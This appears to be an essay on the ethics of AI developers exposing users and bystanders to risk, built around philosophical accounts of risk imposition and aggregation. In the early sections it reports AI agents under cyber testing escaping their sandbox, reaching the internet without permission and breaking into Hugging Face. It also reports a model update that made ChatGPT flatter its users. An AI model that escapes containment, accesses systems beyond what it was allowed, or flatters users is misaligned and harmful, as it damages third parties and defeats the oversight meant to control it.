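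X said that it had zero tolerance for non-consensual nudity and that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. That puts the blame on users, who certainly deserve some, but Grok also gave software for undressing people in photos the reach of a major social network, which earlier tools had never had. One of the largest forums for such fakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Grok was posting more than four times that number of sexualised images of women every day, although a single image is not equivalent to a video.

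### A break-in before any release

In July 2026, while OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack computer systems, AI agents running on those models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity came from a research model kept for internal use. A rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

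OpenAI had warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not understand what this meant, and they let the tests resume. Within days the agents reached the internet again, and the attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were responsible and said so publicly the next day. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 700 agents took part.

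Investigators have measured the intrusion itself quite well. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI says that its own customers' data was not affected. But much of this information comes from OpenAI, the company that caused the damage. It invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluation, adds that the investigators had six days on site and could not query the model involved.

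Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who left after supporting an attempt to remove Altman, says that the companies move too fast to do things well (*They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, a Washington Post article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI's more specific explanation is that these tests lacked the safeguards and monitoring it used elsewhere. Both could be true, since extending existing precautions to every internal test is the kind of job that a company in a hurry puts off, but a slower company might not have done it either.

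OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found in a test that a model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI designed both checks knowing what had happened, so they may overstate how well its safeguards work. Still, they suggest that the product it offered to the public was much safer than what it was running in-house. This may also be true of other companies, since two researchers interviewed by Gioino (2026) in *'We can't trust them completely'* say that AI companies have often not deployed safeguards internally.

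The testing itself exposed Hugging Face to the danger, so more testing would not have prevented the break-in. Meta and Anthropic disclosed similar incidents that summer. A contractor had wrongly given their models internet access during tests, and the models broke into real companies. OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training and delaying its next model, Astra. Anthropic paused some of its outside cybersecurity evaluations, which lowered the risk to bystanders but gave it fewer chances to learn what its models could do before releasing them.

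## When is it wrong to expose people to a risk they have not accepted?

Hugging Face never agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests. Its complaint is easy to state because the agents broke in. But most of the people a developer exposes to a risk come to no harm, and it is harder to say whether the developer has wronged them too. Philosophers use the term "risk imposition" for creating or raising the chance that someone else suffers harm, whether or not the harm follows.

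### Why can't everyone have a right not to be put at risk?

If people had a right against every risk that others create for them, many ordinary activities would be wrong. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. Smith's *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition* gives the example of a man making toast. There is a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, that his toaster will start a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour had a right against every such risk, the man could not make toast, and nobody could drive a car or build a house.

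Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, described each person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without permission, and asked how small a chance of crossing it is already a violation. He considered forbidding only risks whose expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, exceeds a threshold. This would forbid graver harms at lower probabilities, but he could find no principled place to set the threshold. In the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates someone's rights, which suggests a threshold of one penny. That would forbid almost everything, since even a one-in-a-million chance of doing $100,000 of damage has an expected harm of ten cents.

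A higher threshold also has odd results. Suppose it permits any risk of death below 1 in 500,000. Smith imagines a man who puts one bullet in one of 100,000 revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at someone who is asleep. With six chambers to a revolver, the chance of death is 1 in 600,000, so the threshold permits him to fire, yet a bystander would surely be justified in using force to stop him.

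Smith also retells a case from the philosopher David McCarthy, in which a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, a million people downstream each face a chance of one in a million. A threshold between those two figures favours the river, even though the chance that somebody comes to harm there is about 63%. A developer with a billion users is in much the same position as the man by the river, and a rule that looked only at the risk to each person would ask no more of it than of a developer with ten users. (Contractualists, who ask what each person could reasonably object to, disagree over whether to discount an objection by the probability of harm, the ex ante view, or to count it in full when somebody will foreseeably be hurt, the ex post view.)

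The other common reply is to allow risky actions but require compensation. Nozick compared paying only those who are harmed with paying everyone exposed. Paying everyone seems fairer if exposure is itself a wrong, but calculating what each person is owed would be enormously expensive. Someone who uses a toaster would owe something to each neighbour, and a driver would owe something to everyone in town. These debts would make ordinary activities impractical again, which is the problem compensation was supposed to solve. Paying only the injured is far more practical, but it can't help someone who has died, and it implies that a man who endangers others with revolvers owes nothing as long as he never hits anyone.

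Compensation works especially badly for small harms to many people. Nozick noted that if a polluter imposes a cost of twenty cents on each person in the United States, no individual will gain financially by suing. The total today would be nearly $70 million. He also asked how a society could let people impose risks when they could not afford to compensate for the resulting harm, which is the difficulty with an AI catastrophe.

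McCarthy accepts that every risk, however small, infringes a right, but he thinks a good enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, someone who will die without a stranger's medicine may take it if there is no time to ask. On his view, a right against a risk is as strong as the possible harm discounted by its probability. Smith replies that a wish for toast is a very weak reason, and if it can outweigh the neighbour's rights, those rights can't be worth much. Stockholm University's *Towards a Risk-sensitive Account of Moral Rights* objects that people differ in their attitudes to risk, so two people may care very differently about the same expected harm.

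Intentions don't explain the difference between making toast and playing roulette either. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers to make him toast if he fires one of the revolvers at the sleeper. He wants only the toast, but Smith thinks the man is hardly better than someone who plays for the sake of the danger. This counts against a developer that defends a careless release by saying it meant no harm.

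Smith proposes separating how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. A toaster fire would be abnormal because it would call for an explanation, such as a faulty wire, while a shot from a loaded revolver after someone spins the cylinder would not. Language models are hard to classify this way, but because they choose words partly at random, an occasional terrible reply may need no more explanation than the gunshot. If so, a developer can't dismiss the reply as a freak accident, however rare it is.

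### What is wrong with a risk that never becomes harm?

*Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) describes a dispute among philosophers about whether exposing people to a risk harms those who are never injured. Claire Finkelstein holds that exposure is itself a harm. Stephen Perry thinks that talk of risk reflects our ignorance. If a toxin will make 25% of a factory's workers ill because of some feature of their bodies, each worker either has that feature or doesn't, and the 25% is a fact about the group. The same may be true of a chatbot that endangers people prone to delusions and hardly anyone else. But the developer can't tell in advance which users those are, and Perry accepts that exposing people to a risk can violate their rights even if it doesn't harm them. Steigleder concludes that nobody may expose others to serious risks without sufficient reason, but that everyone has a right, within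 limits, to do things that put others at risk.

What complaint does someone have if a risk they were exposed to never harms them? *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) starts with a real case. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, threw rocks at self-driving cars that Google was operating on their streets and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a resident, Mr O'Polka, whose wife said, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test."

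Maheshwari and Nyholm review four earlier accounts that could explain the O'Polka family's complaint. On Aaron James's account, the problem would be the family's lack of control. He argues that people have a basic interest in avoiding risks they don't control, and that one way to respect this interest is to let them decide how much risk to run. A man may be free to play Russian roulette with himself, but the O'Polkas had no choice about sharing their street with test cars.

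Rahul Kumar gives the example of a drunk driver who speeds past a pedestrian without hitting her. She was entitled to expect drivers to keep the risk within certain limits, and he failed to. This reasoning works well for drunk driving, because everyone knows roughly what careful driving involves, but less well for new technology. In 2018 nobody had settled what residents could expect of a driverless car, and the same is still partly true of new AI models.

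John Oberdiek and Maria Paola Ferretti both consider how a risk affects a person's choices. Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps in someone's path. He argues that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of safe options, and that whoever lays the traps claims an authority over those options that belongs to the other person. Ferretti is concerned with how many options a person has overall. On her account, the wrong is the loss of freedom, as when dangerous cars take away the option of a safe walk. She suggests that giving people new options could compensate them.

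Maheshwari and Nyholm think these accounts don't fully explain what is wrong with the power held by those who impose risks. They borrow the idea of domination from republican political philosophy, where one party dominates another when it can interfere with the other's choices at will and with impunity. On this view, a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Self-driving car companies had moved their tests from California to Arizona, where the rules were laxer, and no law required anyone to consult the residents. Even if no car ever hit anyone, the O'Polkas could object that their safety depended on decisions they had little power to contest.

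This is probably the best explanation of the anger in Chandler. But domination concerns who decides, not how much danger there is. Giving the residents a vote would remove much of the domination and leave the cars exactly as dangerous. The account might also condemn ordinary driving, since every driver chooses to put other people at risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that the benefits of driving can outweigh this objection, but that is hard to reconcile with their statement elsewhere that domination is likely to make a risk impermissible regardless of its benefits. Their theory of freedom is also about relations between adults. They allow that endangering a child may be wrong for other reasons, such as a failure of care, and a developer whose chatbot attracts children needs to consider those reasons.

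Frontier developers have much of this kind of power. *The Conscience Fallacy* points out that they set their own safety thresholds. Meta commits to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta judges what is acceptable. California requires large developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks, which makes it harder for a company to break its commitments, but the company still decides what those commitments are.

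### Can a fair exchange of risks replace permission?

Since nearly everything people do endangers others, they may do better to exchange permission to impose risks than to forbid them. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose the normal risks of life, because each would gain the freedom to pursue his own ends. Nozick objects that a child who dies in a road accident has borne the risks of this arrangement without enjoying the freedom.

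In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk and asks when other considerations override it, which he calls the exemption problem. Part of his answer is reciprocity. One person may endanger another by driving if the other may do the same in return. Since modern societies have to trade many kinds of risk and benefit, his more general criterion is that people may put someone at risk as part of a wider system of shared risks, provided that the system is fair and leaves her better off.

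The fair-exchange criterion is stricter than adding up expected harms. Hansson compares giving one person a 90% chance of death with giving each of 100 people a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so minimising expected deaths favours putting the risk on one person. Under the fair-exchange criterion, somebody would have to show that this person also gains from the arrangement, and it is hard to see how they would gain.

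A person who uses a chatbot every day and finds it helpful fits the criterion fairly well, but a pensioner who has never used one and loses her savings to a scam that a chatbot wrote fits it badly. She may gain from AI in other ways, such as better medicines, but whether those gains count depends on how broadly the system is defined, which the criterion doesn't specify. Almost any release passes if the system includes all of modern technology, but few risks to non-users pass if it includes only one model.

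A fair system doesn't excuse carelessness within it. Road traffic may benefit everyone, but those benefits don't depend on drunk driving. Similarly, the general benefits of AI don't justify a developer's decision to skip a useful test that takes few resources. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add a condition to Hansson's, that the system must not involve domination.

### What can consent settle?

Users of a chatbot accept terms of service, which goes some way towards justifying the risks they are exposed to. An adult who knows that chatbots make mistakes, and asks one to plan a holiday, has little reason to complain of being wronged if the hotel is bad. But users accept the terms before they know what the risks are, the developer can't disclose faults it hasn't discovered, and it can change a hosted model afterwards. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*,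 argues that with new technology the information a rational person would need in order to consent is sometimes not available.

Third parties have not accepted the risks of an AI system. A woman whose stalker gets help from a chatbot has not agreed to any terms, and neither has a company whose servers an AI agent breaks into.

A developer can't realistically ask everyone for permission. It can't identify all the people a release might affect, and if it could, it would face the veto problem that Häggström raised. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, any resident with a veto could stop everyone else from driving in her town, and the result would be "a society of stalemates".

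The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a group could consent on behalf of people with similar interests and a similar exposure to the risk. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, any member could again veto the risk. If a majority is enough, the arrangement may still respect people's autonomy, but he doubts that it counts as informed consent. A 60 to 40 vote in Chandler in favour of the test cars would have given the O'Polkas a say and the companies less arbitrary power, but a family that voted no would still have faced a risk it had refused. Häggström's appeal to democratic consent has the same problem, and when people all over the world use a model, it is also unclear who should vote.

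A vote on a finished product comes after decisions that people may want a say in, such as which safeguards the model has or whether the developer should build something else instead. Individual consent is still worth seeking wherever people can easily refuse. For example, a developer can ask for volunteers to try a new version and let everyone else keep the old one.

### Is a release an experiment on the public?

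van de Poel regards the introduction of a new technology as a social experiment. He calls a technology experimental if people have so little experience of operating it that they can't straightforwardly judge its benefits and risks from that experience. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, but Google Glass, a computer worn like a pair of spectacles, was. A new AI model is a mixed case, because the public has several years' experience of chatbots but none of that particular model.

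Van de Poel's proposal responds to a dilemma that David Collingridge described. While a technology is young, society can still change it easily but doesn't know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, people may depend on it so heavily that change is difficult. Better forecasting helps only up to a point, because some effects will still be surprising. It can also draw attention to thrilling but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny self-copying robots that consume the planet. Van de Poel prefers to introduce a technology gradually, monitor its effects and use them to improve it, because he thinks society is experimenting anyway and may as well do so deliberately and responsibly.

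If a release is an experiment on people, it should presumably meet ethical standards like those for other such experiments. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), discussing this proposal, asks why nobody demanded that the iPhone go through anything like the decade of trials a new cancer drug would need. In his own account, van de Poel derives sixteen conditions from four general principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy, and justice. He does this instead of simply copying the rules for medical trials because the risks of technology often fall on whole groups and may be entirely unknown.

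For a model release, avoiding harm would presumably mean starting small and being ready to stop, and doing good would mean having sound reasons to expect a benefit. Respect for autonomy would require the developer at least to tell people that the model is new and how it might fail. Justice would rule out leaving people in a crisis to discover the model's faults for everyone else.

Mr O'Polka had heard the argument that the cars needed real-world experience, and he replied, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake". If a developer learns about faults from use, somebody has to encounter them first, however gradually the developer proceeds.

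### How do the accounts judge the GPT-4o update?

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that led ChatGPT to flatter its users, and then withdrew it. Each account gives some reason both to object to the update and to excuse it.

| Account | Against the update | In its favour |
|---|---|---|
| James: control | Users could not refuse it | They could stop using ChatGPT |
| Kumar: expectations | OpenAI had no launch test for a problem its staff had discussed, and overrode its testers' doubts | Nobody had settled which tests users could expect |
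| Oberdiek: autonomy | Users who relied on ChatGPT for honest advice did not know that it had become less honest | They could still get advice elsewhere |
| Ferretti: options | Asking ChatGPT for advice became a less safe option | The loss lasted only days, and the update may have added other options |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm: domination | OpenAI alone decided when to launch and when to reverse | Most users could leave at little cost |
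| Hansson: fair exchange | People in a crisis may have lost more than they gained | Regular updates probably benefit most users over time |
| van de Poel: experiment | OpenAI changed the model for everyone within two days, without notice | It monitored the results and reversed the change |

Kumar's account most clearly implies that OpenAI acted wrongly, because the company has since accepted that it should have tested for sycophancy and listened to its testers. Hansson's account is probably the most lenient, because it can allow one bad update as part of a system that works to users' advantage, provided that the company corrects its mistakes and the same people aren't harmed every time.

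If OpenAI had tested properly for sycophancy, found nothing alarming and launched the update in the same way, Kumar would have little left to object to. Maheshwari and Nyholm could still object, because users' safety would still depend on a decision they had no part in and could not contest. If OpenAI had instead skipped the test but let users choose between the new version and the old one, that would have answered most of James's complaint but little of Kumar's, since people who choose a new product still expect its maker to have checked it.

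The update also put at risk people who never used ChatGPT. For example, a woman's husband might give up his job because the chatbot praised a hopeless business plan. Most of the points in OpenAI's favour don't apply to her. She could not protect herself by leaving ChatGPT, since only her husband used it, and she had even less control over the update than he did. On Hansson's criterion, her complaint depends partly on whether she benefits from ChatGPT in other ways, and she may well have benefited if her husband had used it for years to earn their living.

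## Do very small risks to very many people add up to a wrong?

The woman whose husband trusts ChatGPT faces only a small risk from any one update, and so do the many millions of other people who live or work with a user. Perhaps none of them individually has much to complain about. The release may still be wrong because there are so many of them, but that depends on whether it makes sense to add up the harms and benefits of different people, which philosophers call aggregation.

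### Can five minutes outweigh a life?

The simplest view is that risks add up. If a fault has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing each of 800 million users, it will kill eight people on average, and the developer should take this about as seriously as eight deaths it could foresee.

But benefits add up too. Suppose the same model saves each user five minutes. Together the users gain about 7,600 years, while eight people who each die 50 years early lose 400 in total. A developer that simply compared the totals would release the model, even if it knew who the eight people would be. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) describes a case in which killing one man would spare ten million people slight discomfort. If enough people would benefit, comparing totals would favour killing him.

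Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, takes up an observation by C. S. Lewis that may explain what has gone wrong here. If two people in a room each have a toothache of intensity *x*, nobody in the room has a pain of 2*x*. Likewise, nobody gains 7,600 years. But nobody dies eight times either, and eight deaths still seem worse than one. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, points out that someone who refuses to aggregate at all can't say that stopping a million people from each breaking a leg is more important than stopping one person from breaking both. Francis instead assumes partial aggregation, on which enough lost limbs can outweigh a death but no number of headaches can. On that view the saved minutes don't count against the deaths, and the developer needs weightier benefits to justify the release.

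### Comparing objections one person at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed contractualism, the best-known theory that avoids adding up harms to different people. On his account, an action is wrong if it would break principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object to a principle only because of what it does to them, so ten million people can't combine their objections to slight discomfort. Nor can someone reasonably reject a principle because it burdens them if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. One person's objection to dying is far stronger than any other person's objection to slight discomfort, so it is wrong to kill someone to make others more comfortable, however many would benefit.

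In Bob's case everyone knows who will die, but this is rarely true when an AI system is released. Endörfer therefore turns to air travel, an example several contractualists have discussed. In this example, ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one in a million chance, over a lifetime, of being severely injured by a falling piece of aeroplane. One of them, an Amish farmer called Jeb, loses his left arm this way while working in his field. Endörfer asks whether it is wrong to permit the flights.

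Ex ante contractualists consider the objections that people could make before anyone knows whom the debris will hit. Each person under a flight path can object only to a one in a million chance of injury. A passenger has a much stronger objection to giving up flying altogether, so the flights are permissible. They would still be permissible if ten billion people lived under the flight paths, because ex ante contractualists never add objections together.

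Ex post contractualists consider the objections that people could make once the expected injuries have happened. We already know that about ten people will be injured, though we can't name them. Each could object to the whole injury, which is worse than anything a passenger would suffer by staying on the ground, so the flights seem wrong. Scanlon originally took this view but later adopted the ex ante one, crediting the philosopher Johann Frick.

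### When is a harm foreseeable?

Some risks are permissible on the ex post view. If a harm will probably never happen to anyone, there is no victim whose objection must count in full. Endörfer proposes that when *n* people face the same risk, a harm is foreseeable once each person's risk reaches about 1/*n*.

He also describes this as the point where the chance of at least one victim is close to 100%, which isn't quite right. At a risk of 1/*n*, the expected number of victims is one, but if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one victim is only about 63%. The difference doesn't affect the air-travel case, where each person's risk is ten times the threshold and at least one injury is almost certain.

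Under this threshold, the number of users a company has matters morally. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing each user. For a company with a million users, that risk is a hundredth of the threshold, so an ex post contractualist may discount the harm by its improbability. For a company with 800 million users, the same risk is eight times the threshold, and the harm counts in full. The larger company should expect about eight deaths, but each user's risk is the same in both cases, so an ex ante contractualist would say that the users' objections are equally weak.

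A developer presumably can't avoid the threshold by releasing its model to 1,000 groups of 800,000 people, one after another, because Endörfer applies the threshold to permission for a type of conduct, so the groups would count together. But then a start-up's release might count together with everybody else's, and its small reach would no longer excuse it. James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, suggests a way to tell these cases apart. The chance that a driver will kill someone on a trip to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, but an authority that regulates thousands of such trips can see the pattern and should take account of it. A developer with 800 million users is more like the authority, because a single decision by the developer exposes all of them to the risk.

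The threshold is harder to apply when failures are correlated. In the earlier example, an update has a 1% chance of carrying a flaw that would harm 8,000 of 800 million users. The expected number of victims is 80, so each person's risk is 80 times the threshold. But there is a 99% chance that the update harms nobody. The harm is foreseeable if we go by the expected number of victims, but not if we go by the chance that anyone will be harmed.

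Whether small risks add up matters most for catastrophes. Francis imagines a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will all die. Protecting New York would save 800 people on average, yet the most common ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, because each New Yorker's risk is small and probably none of them will die. Francis would protect New York, arguing that a small risk of death weighs less than a certain death but can still compete with it. This seems right for developers too, since a developer that considered only probable harms could spend its whole safety budget on everyday faults and nothing on catastrophes.

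Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives ex post contractualists another reason to care about how many people use a model. Suppose you must either fire a six-chamber revolver loaded with one round at a person, or destroy an opaque box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The chance of killing someone is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because you certainly owe the person facing the revolver a justification, while there may be nobody in the box to owe one to. The more users a model has, the less its developer can assume that there is nobody to whom it owes a justification. A company with 1,000 users may not know whether any of them is prone to delusions, but OpenAI's own estimates indicate that many of its users probably are.

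### Why judge a risk before anyone is hurt?

Frick's main argument for the ex ante view, which Rüger sets out before criticising it, uses a choice between two vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. Vaccine 1 saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will die. The ex post view favours Vaccine 1, because a child's objection to dying is stronger than any child's objection to a paralysed leg.

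Suppose that for Ann, one of the children, a healthy life is worth 10, a life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, and Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. If the doctors give Ann Vaccine 2 and she dies, they can tell her parents that they did what was best for her on the evidence they had, which they could not say if they had given her Vaccine 1.

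This argument is powerful when everyone exposed to a risk also stands to gain from it, as many chatbot users do. It doesn't apply to Jeb, who gains nothing from the flights. To permit them, an ex ante contractualist has to weigh his small risk against other people's benefits.

James defends the ex ante view with the example of ambulances, which may break traffic rules because each of us is better off if they are fast, despite the risk that one will run us over. Endörfer replies that the ex post view can permit this too. People die whether or not ambulances speed, so the number of deaths can break the tie, and if speeding ambulances killed more people than they saved, we would surely slow them down. The same reasoning would permit a chatbot that talked more people out of suicide than into it, but not one that caused deaths and only saved its users time.

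A standard objection to the ex ante view is that it seems to allow monstrous lotteries. For example, a rule that picked a few people at random for painful medical experiments might improve everyone's prospects before the draw. According to Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Frick answers that each stage of a policy must be justifiable to each person at the time. Nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject once it was about to begin. For a developer, this means a justification that was good at launch can later fail. If it learns after release that its model is feeding a particular user's delusions, it can't justify this to him by pointing out that his risk was tiny at launch.

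### Does it matter whether we know who the victims are?

Rüger thinks that the ex ante view reintroduces aggregation. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of which are made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he fires at the one ordinary box or at the other 25. If he fires at the ordinary box, the person inside will die. If he fires at the others, the cracking glass will permanently disfigure all 25 hostages and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would spare her, because her objection to dying is much stronger than any other hostage's objection to being disfigured.

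Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where. Each hostage then has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If the villain fires at that box, each hostage's expected well-being is 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is about 9.52. The ex ante view now favours killing the person in the ordinary box, although only what people know has changed. With fewer than 20 people behind the heavy glass, it would favour firing at them instead.

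The example suggests that developers have a worrying incentive not to find out which users their models endanger. Each user has only a weak objection while the developer doesn't know, but a few have very strong ones once it does. Frick would excuse the developer's ignorance only if finding out would take more than could justifiably be expected of it, so an ex ante contractualist can still criticise a developer that could easily have looked.

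Sophia Reibetanz Moreau offers another difficult case for the ex ante view. One of 100 labourers is certain to step on a buried mine unless a sick villager clears it, but clearing it would give her pneumonia. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1 in 100 chance of being injured, however, so on the ex ante view each labourer's objection is only a tenth as strong as hers, and she may stay in bed. Most people would say that she should clear the mine. The case is less damaging to the view when applied to a developer, which can spread the cost of a precaution over its shareholders and customers instead of making one person bear it.

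The ex ante view also gives implausible answers when the harms on both sides are equally bad. In another of Francis's examples, you can save from death either one known Californian or 800 New Yorkers who will be picked by lottery from eight million. Each of the eight million has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, so the ex ante view favours saving the Californian. Frick accepts that other moral considerations, such as people's overall well-being, must sometimes override the ex ante view. Francis replies that if those considerations give the right answers by themselves, it is unclear why we need the ex ante view.

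In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, Fried doubts that contractualists can escape aggregation. If people choose principles before they know how things will turn out for them, they will mostly choose whatever produces the most benefit on average, which is what aggregation recommends. If they choose knowing their fate, someone who would be badly hurt will veto almost any principle, producing what the philosopher John Broome called "moral gridlock". Fried also rejects the idea that redescribing a risk changes its moral character. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive it, "a one in a million risk" and "ten deaths" describe the same vaccinations.

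Fried accepts that the ex ante view can differ from aggregation when some people face more of the risk and get less of the benefit. She considers such cases exceptional, but they may be fairly common with AI, because people who never use a chatbot can still be harmed by those who do.

### Can an objection include both the harm and the risk?

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. Like ex post contractualists, he looks at people's lives after the event, but he lets people object both to the harm they suffered and to the risk they lived under. If somebody plays Russian roulette on a man, the man can object to the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and to the harm as well if it does.

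Under Vaccine 1, each child can object to a paralysed leg and to a policy that was certain to cause it. Under Vaccine 2, a child who dies can object to death and to a 1 in 1,000 risk of it. Suikkanen argues that if living under a serious risk is a strong enough objection, the children with paralysed legs have the stronger combined objection, so Vaccine 2 is the right choice.

Suikkanen's view explains why a family might complain about a driverless car that narrowly missed their son. But it comes close to counting the paralysed leg twice, once as a harm and once as a certainty of that harm. It also gives little guidance until someone decides how much weight a risk should have. Suikkanen says that some version of his view will match whatever the right verdicts are in such cases. That protects the view from counterexamples, but a developer that doesn't already know the right verdict can't use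 it to find out.

### What do we owe the people who are hit?

Endörfer's own argument against the ex ante view concerns compensation. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for an injury like Jeb's. Airlines could pay that sum to each injured person, or they could pay 50 cents in advance to each of the ten million people at risk and nothing afterwards. Either scheme costs about $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand. If the airlines raised the advance payment to a dollar, someone who cared only about average gains would prefer it. Yet it would be callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that the dollar was his compensation.

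One reply is that most people dislike risk and would rather be insured. Endörfer answers that a somewhat larger advance payment would win them over. Another reply is that we have a general duty to help people who are badly hurt. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still much worse off than he needs to be. If it is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view can permit the flights too, so the ex ante view loses its main advantage, which is that it forbids less.

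An ex ante contractualist could probably accept the generous duty. Frick's test requires that a refusal to help be justifiable to Jeb when he asks, and by then his injury is certain. If 100 million passengers shared the $5 million bill, each would pay five cents. The two views would then agree about Jeb, but they would still differ about deaths, because no payment can compensate someone who has died.

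Full compensation makes the ex post view much less restrictive, since a victim who ends up no worse off no longer has the strongest objection. But some acts remain wrong even with compensation. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five rounds into a six-chamber gun, fires at people's legs and pays for the damage. This is wrong because it treats people in a way they could reject no matter how much they were paid. Endörfer also accepts that we should give up a practice if it will foreseeably kill people and its benefits are much less serious than death. He suggests that perhaps we should not draw flight paths over people's homes.

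### Should a developer protect the most vulnerable or the most people?

The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose noticed that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. Reducing everyone's risk slightly may therefore save the most lives while doing very little for any one person. This is known as the prevention paradox. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, John recalls an epidemiologist who gave a stirring talk on this idea and then complained that the police had fined his friend for driving "just over 80" on the motorway instead of going after boy racers.

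Suppose that one million of a chatbot's 800 million users are in crisis, and that each has a 1 in 50,000 chance of serious harm. Each of the others has a 1 in 10 million chance. The users in crisis face 200 times the risk but account for about 20 of the 100 expected cases. A safeguard that halved their risk would prevent 10 cases, and one that halved everybody else's would prevent 40.

If the developer can afford only one safeguard, aggregation favours the one that protects everybody else, and so does the ex post view, at least when the harms are equally bad and numbers may break ties. The ex ante view favours the one that protects the vulnerable users, because each of them has much more to gain. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases but perhaps not all. He thinks we have good reasons both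 to protect the people in most danger and to prevent the most harm, and that we can't always do both. A developer with a large safety budget can often afford both safeguards, and has to choose only when they compete for the same staff or make the model less useful.

### What do the views require of a chatbot's developer?

Suppose a chatbot has 800 million users who find it useful, and a billion bystanders gain nothing from it. It has a 1 in 100 million chance of leading to each user's death, and the same chance of helping a scammer take $50,000 from each bystander. The developer should expect eight deaths and ten frauds.

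| View | Deaths among users | Frauds against bystanders |
|---|---|---|
| Full aggregation | Release if the total benefits outweigh the total harms | The same test, regardless of who gains and who loses |
| Ex ante contractualism | Release if each user's prospects improve | Release, because each bystander's objection is tiny |
| Ex post contractualism | Hold back unless the model prevents more harms as grave as death | Release if the victims receive full compensation |
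| Suikkanen's view | Depends on how strongly users can object to the risk itself | Depends on the same weighting for bystanders |

Partial aggregation is missing from the table because it needs a further view about risk before it gives an answer.

All these views require the developer to take inexpensive precautions that leave the benefits intact. For an aggregationist, eight lives outweigh a small expense. Endörfer uses an argument from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai to explain that, even on the ex ante view, people can reasonably reject a risk if they could get a similar benefit at lower risk. The requirement is stronger for widely used systems, because more users share the fixed cost of a test.

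The views disagree about precautions that take something valuable away from users, such as a long delay. An ex post contractualist may demand the delay to prevent eight deaths, while an ex ante contractualist will ask whether each user would be better off waiting. A user who faces a 1 in 100 million risk of death from a useful chatbot may well be better off without the delay.

Compensating the ten fraud victims would cost $500,000, less than a tenth of a cent per user. But they would be hard to find, because a pensioner who loses her savings to a scam usually can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the message, let alone which one. Unless the developer can reach such victims, perhaps through a common fund, it can't rely on compensation to answer the ex post objection and has to prevent more of the frauds instead.

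## Why should the developer bear a special responsibility?

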